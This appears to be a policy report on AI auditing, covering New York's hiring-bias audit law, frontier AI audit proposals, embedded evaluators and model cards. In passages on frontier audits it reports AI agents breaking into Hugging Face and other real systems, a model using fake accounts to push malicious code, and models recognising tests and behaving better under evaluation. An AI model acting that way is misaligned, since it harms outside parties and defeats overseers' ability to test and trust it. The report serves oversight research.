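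*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger collection and confirms that published audits are rare. The researchers searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that employers and software vendors had published by early November 2024. The reports included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants, and such software often includes automated screening.

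### Why so few audits appeared

The law lets employers decide whether it applies to them. Under the city's rules, it covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, meaning that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same product on similar candidates, and only one would need an audit. When the research team wrote to the employers in its sample, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. Nobody outside the companies could check, a problem that Wright and colleagues called "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or was never subject to it.

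Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. A published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant sue, and it could draw the attention of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Daily fines for one violation at the maximum rate would total $547,500 over a year, but a federal civil suit could cost much more. In a companion study, some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post the results.

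The published results suggest that something like this was happening. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.80, while auditors interviewed for the companion study thought that many products on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level for some group. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 in two categories before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it stopped using the software.

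The larger collection looks worse. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of its audits contained at least one ratio below 0.80. The two results are compatible, because a single audit can report dozens of ratios and one low ratio is enough to count it towards the 53%.

Even a good ratio may mean little, because in 83% of the audits the auditors left out applicants who had not stated their race or sex. Suppose again that 40 of 100 men pass, but that 36 of 100 women pass too, which gives a ratio of 0.90. Another 25 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 25 were women whom the software rejected, the women's selection rate would be 36/125, or 0.288, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. If all 25 were women whom it passed, the ratio would rise to 1.22. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios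 could be below 0.80, though they acknowledge that this assumes an extreme case. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28%.

Some auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows when an employer has too little data of its own. In one case, the test data were random numbers generated by a computer. Employers can also pool their data with data from other companies that use the same product, so a company's published audit may include few or none of its own applicants.

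With software that scores candidates, a further problem is that the law requires auditors to count how many people in each group score above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs. A product could put equal shares of men and women above the median and still give men nearly all of the top scores. The audit would find no disparity, but an employer that interviewed only the top tenth would interview hardly any women.

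### Who was checking?

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Candidates can complain only after learning that software helped to reject them and that the employer should have had it audited. The employer controls much of that information.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's hotline for public complaints, and 75% of those calls never reached the department. In one case the operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

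The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality and independence of the audits, the data behind them and how the companies had posted them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with the law firm's.

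All 32 companies had already published an audit. To find them, the department relied on lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group that employed two of the people who wrote *Auditing the Audits*. The department's review therefore could not catch an employer that had published nothing.

Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. In its reply, the city blamed a lack of resources for the reliance on complaints, which supports the Comptroller's view. But money can't be the whole explanation. According to the summary in Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the department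 admitted that it had little technical expertise, yet it often didn't ask for the help it had arranged from the city's technology office.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints, closer review of audits and more use of the technology office. It declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators nobody had complained about, which leaves the main weakness in place.

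WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, reports that the agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. But pricing and subscriptions are also high on his agenda, so the new staff will have to divide their time between those areas and hiring audits.

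### Can an audit make things worse?

Some critics think that weak audits do harm beyond wasting employers' and the city's money. The AI Now Institute argued in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) that audits should not be the main policy response to harmful AI. It said that technical audits tend to treat bias as a flaw that engineers can remove from a product, which distracts from whether anyone should use the product at all. They can also draw effort away from stronger rules and strengthen the large technology companies, which have the money and expertise to shape how auditing works.

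*AI Auditing* (2024), by Birhane, Steed and colleagues, examined audits by academics, journalists, civil-society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Only some of these audits had led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Birhane and colleagues tried to identify what the effective audits had in common, including their design and the institutions the auditors worked in.

New York provides some evidence that audits can make a product look better than it is. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result green. One auditor gave products a "pass" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found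 no published audit in which that auditor had failed a product. A rejected applicant who saw such a result might well decide not to complain.

The evidence that audits displace stronger rules is weaker. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated it as a civil-rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it, though the state has postponed its detailed rules on notifying employees. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's framework but requires employers to tell people about the software, not to audit it for bias. Courts there may consider an employer's own testing for bias when someone alleges discrimination. New York's law therefore hasn't stopped other states from regulating discriminatory outcomes directly, but neither Illinois nor Connecticut has made audits compulsory.

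Defenders of auditing reply that New York's law failed because of poor access, vague standards and weak enforcement, all of which lawmakers could fix. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law and its rules largely leave auditors, or some future standards body, to decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is a particular difficulty because the law regulates employers, while vendors usually hold the training data and control the software. An employer that wants a thorough audit may therefore be unable to give its auditor the necessary access.

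This reply explains most of what went wrong in New York, but face analysis shows that it doesn't fully answer the AI Now Institute. The first audit and its follow-up showed that companies could make their products far more accurate for darker-skinned women, but couldn't settle whether the police should use face recognition. A more accurate product might even make surveillance more attractive. Auditors can only apply the criteria they are given, so lawmakers still have to decide which uses to forbid.

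### Lessons for other audit laws

The bias audits built some auditing capacity, though less than the shared-capacity claim requires. Gerchick and colleagues counted eleven auditors in their collection. The standard audit produced a table of selection rates by race and sex, which would be of little use for checking whether a frontier model can help make a weapon. The law did make some employers examine their software, and at least one told researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The knowledge of how an audit law fails carries over best to the governance of catastrophic AI risk.

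A company should not be able to decide whether the law applies to it. Wright and colleagues would require an audit of any software that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would go further and make employers register an audit with the regulator before using the software. Both groups want one public collection of audits in a standard format. Employers sometimes post a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which makes it hard to tell whether the software has improved.

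Complaints are a poor way to detect violations that victims can't see. Many applicants will never know that software ranked them, and people who might be harmed by a future catastrophe have even less to report. A regulator in either field has to look for violators itself, including among companies that have published nothing.

A company that picks and pays its own auditor can also look for a lenient one. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution in which both companies and third-party auditors had reported false data. In one of those studies, an experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors were paid from a central fund, and other inspectors sometimes checked their readings. They reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The reform changed several things at once, so the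 experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, but none of the changes was specific to pollution.

Lawmakers also have to decide what follows from a bad result. New York required only publication, which exposed honest employers to lawsuits and gave the others a good reason not to publish. A minimum impact ratio would give the audit some force, though Wright and colleagues admit that any number would be somewhat arbitrary. A minimum would also increase the temptation to manipulate the data, as long as companies choose their own auditors. Legal protection for employers that publish poor results might persuade more of them to publish, but it could also deprive rejected applicants of the lawsuits that make those results costly.

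## What must an audit of a frontier AI company do that a bias audit does not?

An auditor needs little more than a table of applicants and a formula to audit hiring software under New York's law. There is no formula for determining whether a frontier developer's models could help someone make a weapon or escape human control, and most of the relevant evidence is inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to examine such a company. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI models or promote audits of them, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research. They therefore have an interest in the proposal's success, but they are also unusually well placed to know what current assessments miss.

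The proposal defines frontier AI auditing as work in which outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. It covers companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. It mostly leaves aside open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because access and safeguards work differently for them.

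### The whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks and developing biological weapons. Unintended behaviour ranges from an AI agent permanently deleting critical files to a system resisting human oversight. Information security covers theft of a model or users' data, and sabotage of the model. Emergent social phenomena include emotional dependence on chatbots and the role of chatbots in self-harm.

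The list mixes present harms with potentially catastrophic ones. To check it, the team compared it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. It covered all of them except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as incidents with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that weren't very harmful, such as invented citations in a book about machine learning. Discrimination isn't among the team's examples, though a model's bias could presumably count as unintended behaviour. Someone mainly worried about biased hiring software would gain little from these audits, because they examine the developers of frontier models and not the employers and vendors that build on those models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that particular uses will need their own assessments.

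A New York audit examines one tool, but a frontier audit would examine the whole company, because an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the business that runs it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one. The auditor may test the company's flagship chatbot while staff use a riskier model internally. The company may change the chatbot's filters or give it new tools after the test. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a single conversation may still contribute to harm as part of an agent that carries out many steps. And a company may protect its public product well but its stored model weights badly. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the public product's safeguards. At least two frontier companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

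Auditors of a frontier AI company would look at hardware and management as well as models. A company that can't account for its computing power may not understand its own activities, or it may be hiding a large training run. Interviews with staff can show whether managers follow the written rules for approving a release, and who has the authority to stop one.

### How sure can an auditor be?

Financial auditors distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance so readers know how far to rely on a report. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the same purpose. The table gives their January 2026 estimates of readiness dates and costs, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

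| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a system and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a given dangerous capability | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Possible now; $300,000 to $600,000 |
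| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, decision records, interviews, some logs | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules for a release | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026; about $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
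| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by separate teams; tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | The company is complying even if it has tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says, much as some New York auditors accepted whatever data the employer gave them. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that a rich and determined company may be cheating. That standard comes from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think it may one day be necessary for verifying a US-China agreement on AI safety.

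They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and their dates for both depend on heavy investment starting soon. Audits that could rule out a hidden model or a secret training run therefore still needed research when they wrote.

### What came from bias audits

Much of the proposal would be familiar to the practitioners Ojewale and colleagues interviewed. Brundage and colleagues say in a footnote that they built on field scans of algorithmic auditing, designs for third-party audit systems and frameworks for internal algorithmic audits. The influence of this earlier work is clearest in the rules for auditors.

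Those rules start with independence. A lead auditor would hold no shares in the company, people moving between auditors and developers would observe a cooling-off period, and no audit firm would depend on one client for much of its revenue. Other professions often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that frontier auditors might need a higher cap because they have so few possible clients.

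An accreditation programme would certify auditors at different levels and in different specialisms, and a supervisor modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could withdraw the certificate. Auditors who acted in good faith and followed established practice would get legal protection, or "safe harbour", which would address the fear of lawsuits that outside auditors described to Ojewale and colleagues. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. New York's law had no such rule, so outsiders could not draw any conclusion when they found no audit.

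Besides bias auditing, Brundage and colleagues borrowed from accountancy, aviation, food safety and penetration testing, in which hired hackers attack a client's computers to find weaknesses. Those fields also influenced algorithmic auditing, so some of the resemblance between frontier AI audits and bias audits comes from shared sources.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) provides further evidence that frontier audits descend from bias audits. It cites the 2014 proposal by Sandvig and colleagues for auditing software, the internal audit framework by Raji and colleagues, the practitioner survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues and two studies of New York's Local Law 144. It also cites *Frontier AI Auditing* and research on models that scheme or pretend to share their developers' aims. Sarah Cen had earlier criticised the New York law for being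 vague about evidence. The citations show that some researchers see bias audits and frontier audits as a single subject, but not that a person trained to do one could do the other.

Some parts of a frontier AI audit have no real precedent in bias auditing. Hiring software causes harm when an employer uses it, but a frontier developer may run its most dangerous model only internally, so the audit must cover internal use. It must also assess whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model, which bias auditors have had little reason to consider.

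Deception by the company is only partly new. Goyal and colleagues cite work from as early as 2019 on how a company could manipulate evidence to make an unfair model look fair. But a language model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being audited, which hiring software doesn't do.

### What does access buy?

Goyal and colleagues tested how useful different resources are for three kinds of audit. In each audit, a small neural network called a probe served as the auditor. The researchers varied the probe's access to the model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its size, which they used as a measure of computing power.

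The first task was a simple fairness audit. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, and the probe had to estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large probe, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Queries helped more because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so it can be estimated from the outputs alone.

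In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect the substitution. The researchers measured how often the probe rated a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A probe with access only to the classifier's final predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it made. It did better only with access to the raw scores behind the predictions, and better still with access to the classifier's internal layers.

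The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Probes with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internals scored 0.90 on average. Probes with access to one internal layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. More transcripts made up for the lack of access in only one of the four models.

These scores came from lies that the models told on instruction, the same kind of lie the researchers had used to train the probes. On other kinds of lie, the average score with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra data often made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because it fitted the probes too closely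 to the old kind.

The first two tasks used toy models with five inputs, and the third used benchmark data, so the numbers won't carry over to a real audit. Other detection methods might also do better. But the results suggest a limit to how much the two fields can share. Sampling and statistics, the bias auditor's main skills, were enough for the fairness task. Detecting deception required access that companies resist giving, and even a probe with that access was unreliable on lies that weren't in its training data. An auditor trying to catch the lie that comes before a catastrophe would face the same problem, because there are no labelled examples of that lie to train a detector on.

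Outsiders rarely get this much access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

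### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even with unlimited access, an auditor who found no failures in testing could not rule out rare ones. Suppose a model fails dangerously with probability *p* on each use, and an auditor runs *n* independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor can set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p* to find the largest failure rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

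| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate the tests can't rule out | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

An auditor who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a thousand failures in the next million uses, and popular models handle far more than a million requests. Those failures would hardly matter if a chatbot were giving bad restaurant advice, but even one might be too many if a system could help start an epidemic.

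Bias audits avoid this problem because they measure common outcomes. Suppose hiring software passes 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women. The gap is 16 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. With only 2,000 records, the auditor can be confident that the software passes the two groups at very different rates.

A frontier auditor can improve on random testing in several ways. Red teams, for example, can concentrate on the situations most likely to cause a failure, so they find a fault in far fewer attempts. If they find nothing, though, the calculation applies only to the situations they tried. Misuse makes the average failure rate even less informative, because attackers search for the rare prompt that works and can then reuse it.

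Another approach is to show that a model cannot do serious damage even when it tries. This avoids the question of how often it would try, but the argument no longer works once the model's successor can do such damage.

Auditors can also examine records of what models have already done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. If each incident took up one transcript, the rate was about 1 in 47,000, and an auditor who ran 3,000 similar tests would have had a 94% chance of seeing no such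 incident.

Preparing transcripts for an outside review by METR led Anthropic to a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, narrowed them down to 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. It found nothing else as serious. But this final search relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, so an outside auditor would want to check the result by other means.

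### When the model recognises the test

The rule of three assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 tests show its normal behaviour, so a clean result can't rule out 10,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognises every test, extra tests reveal nothing more about its normal behaviour. The auditor doesn't know how many tests the model recognises, so can't simply correct the figure.

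Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. In an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into accepting malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested.

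Both explanations predict better behaviour, so more tests of the same kind can't settle the dispute. An auditor would need tests that a model can't distinguish from real work, records of real use, or a way to tell from the model's internals whether it has recognised a test. The lie-detection results suggest that auditors shouldn't rely too heavily on a detector based on internals, since it might fail on a model that represents the suspicion of being tested in a different way.

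### Auditors inside the companies

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has made many of the early attempts at frontier auditing. In October 2025, it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, about whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

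METR then moved from assessing single models towards assessing whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said that regularly repeating such assessments looked much more promising for misalignment risks than examining one model when a company releases it. (A model is misaligned if its aims conflict with those its developers intended.) METR's experience supports the company-wide approach that Brundage and colleagues had recommended a few months earlier.

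In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain categories of information. Examples include customer data, privileged legal material and details of model architecture (Dmytro Sizov, InternetUA, 2026).

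OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This depth of access goes well beyond AAL-1. Both companies' arrangements are voluntary and still lack the accreditation and outside supervision that Brundage and colleagues want.

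METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report is an example of the kind of judgement these audits produce. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, without the new employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

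METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

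The reviewers accepted the company's conclusion, but they doubted much of the argument for it and their own ability to notice if the conclusion became false. A bias audit has no equivalent of this result. A simple pass would have concealed the most useful part of the review, which is that the reassurance depends on the models not becoming much more capable.

### How much can the public check?

The conflict between access and openness was much sharper in METR's next assessment, which concerned the risk that AI systems could speed up research and development, especially of AI itself, to a dangerous degree. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models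 might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says at the start that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still can't judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, and METR says much of it was open to several interpretations.

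There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic points out that criminals could exploit certain details and that other details are commercially sensitive. Publication in this case might also have increased the danger, because a description of how one company speeds up its AI research could help its rivals do the same. There was less reason to keep New York's bias audits secret, because a competitor can learn very little about how the software works from a table of selection rates.

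Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, made the case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), published six weeks before the November assessment. Cotra argued that it was too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying", because companies' claims about whether humans could lose control of AI were too vague to verify and researchers had no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra therefore wanted outside investigators to work more like scientists, by producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they could. Competing developers could then copy safety methods that worked, independent scientists could help to set standards, and everyone could see which evaluators did good work.

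The point about judging evaluators is the hardest for defenders of confidential audits to answer, because the public can't tell a rigorous auditor from a lenient one if both publish only a conclusion. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. They also want auditors to document their methods well enough for another auditor or a supervisor to check the results. That would help only if someone with access and no stake in the outcome does the checking. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, also thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

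Technology may eventually ease the conflict. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an auditor test a model without seeing the company's secrets or revealing the tests to the company. So far they have used it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### Who pays, and who can end the audit?

The New York auditors worked for the companies they audited, and so would most frontier auditors if the field grows without new rules. Brundage and colleagues think that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, since an auditor may still expect to lose its next contract or its access after a harsh report. They wanted developers and auditors to make progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The pollution experiment in Gujarat, where auditors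 paid from a central fund reported more truthfully, supports that approach.

METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but critics doubt that this makes it independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), by the newsletter writer SE Gyges, concludes that it is not. METR accepts free use of the companies' models for research, which would otherwise be expensive. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges considers these ties the most serious objection, since an accountant with similar ones would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR also has only about 35 staff, compared with thousands at Anthropic. Gyges gives the least weight to Anthropic's ability to end METR's access at any time, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

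Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison with bank examiners a "malicious lie", and METR's record counts against the idea that it approves whatever Anthropic writes. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) said that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The October and November reviews were also critical. But this record doesn't rule out a subtler influence on what evaluators choose to examine or how strongly they word their doubts. The problem of access also remains, since evaluators who can lose it at any time have to consider how much the company will tolerate.

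A law can remove that power. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, so they will be able to change auditors but not go without one. If developers also choose and pay their auditors, as employers do in New York, they can look for lenient ones. The state will also need enough qualified auditors, and the field is still small. Brundage and colleagues worry that it may have to grow too fast to maintain its standards.

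An annual audit suits the parts of a company that change slowly, such as its management, security and safety culture. Models, filters and tools can change within days, so Brundage and colleagues propose that automated systems monitor them continuously and suspend a certificate when something important changes. AAL-2 includes only limited monitoring of this kind. AAL-3 includes extensive monitoring, and they thought it might be ready a year before the Illinois duty begins if developers, governments and philanthropists paid for the research.

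## Do model cards and datasheets work for frontier models?

Few people will examine a frontier model from inside the company that built it, as METR's evaluators do. Everyone else depends largely on what the developer publishes, and for a leading model the main document is usually a system card. Most of a system card's contents are new, although it looks like a longer version of the model cards that researchers designed in 2018 for much simpler software.

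### What the first forms asked for

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a developer to fill in nine sections, starting with *model details*, such as the version, date, model type, licence and a contact address. Under *intended use*, the developer would name the tasks and users it had in mind and warn against unsuitable uses, an idea that came partly from warning labels on food and toys. Under *factors*, it would list anything likely to affect performance, including the people in the data, the equipment (such as the type of camera) and the environment (such as the lighting).

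Sections on *metrics*, *evaluation data* and *training data* would explain how the developer measured performance and what data it used. The results would go under *quantitative analyses*. *Ethical considerations* would cover risks, safeguards and any effect on decisions about human life, and *caveats and recommendations* would come last. Mitchell and colleagues made a large concession on training data. Because it might be proprietary, a developer could give only basic details, such as how different groups were distributed in it.

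The developer was supposed to break the results down by group and by combinations of groups. The argument for combinations came from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote about a lawsuit against General Motors that failed in 1976. Emma DeGraffenreid and others claimed that the company discriminated against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory jobs. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so separate figures for sex and race would have hidden the problem.

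One of the paper's two sample cards covered software that detects abusive comments. The card showed that the first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that a later version had improved.

For datasets, Gebru and colleagues grouped their questions by the stages of a dataset's life:

| Part of the datasheet | Examples of the questions |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, why, and who paid for it? |
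| Composition | What does it contain? Is any of it confidential or sensitive? |
| Collection | How did the creators get the data, and what did they pay the workers? Did the people in it consent? |
| Preprocessing | How did the creators clean and label the data? Did they keep the original? |
| Uses | What could people use it for, and what should they avoid? |
| Distribution | Who can have it, and under what licence? |
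| Maintenance | Who will correct errors? What happens to old versions? |

Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the answers to datasheet questions because they hoped that writing them would make people reconsider how they were building the dataset. Product teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the form. They also followed lawyers' advice to remove explicit questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations.

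These questions suit a dataset that a team has assembled deliberately. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that people who collect data from websites often can't find out who is in it or ask for consent. Frontier developers take much of their training data from the web.

### From model cards to legal duties

Gebru and colleagues describe model cards as follow-up work to datasheets, and mention the "factsheets" for AI services that IBM researchers proposed around the same time. The link to system cards is less well documented. Bova et al. (2024) write in *Both eyes open* that OpenAI adopted an existing system-card framework for GPT-4, and they cite the model-card paper among their sources. This shows that outside researchers saw a connection, but not that OpenAI's staff worked from the 2018 model-card form.

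Anthropic has used both "model card" and "system card" for the same kind of document. According to the list of corrections in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company changed "model card" to "system card" on one page in February, but another entry still refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card".

California's SB 53 requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law lets developers put this information in a larger document and gives system cards and model cards as examples, so it builds on an existing industry practice.

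The list of required contents is weaker evidence that the law drew on the 2018 form. That form includes intended uses and restrictions, but any product manual might too. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) trace the law's general approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims.

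The European Union asks developers for more detail but makes less of it public. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and the code of practice provides a standard form. The form covers the model's design, size, intended uses, training process, computing power and energy use. It also covers where the training data came from and how the developer selected it and checked it for bias. Regulators can request the completed form, and companies that build on the model can request parts of it. The public gets a summary of the training content. For models that pose systemic risks, the code also requires developers to report to the EU's AI Office on how they assessed and reduced those risks.

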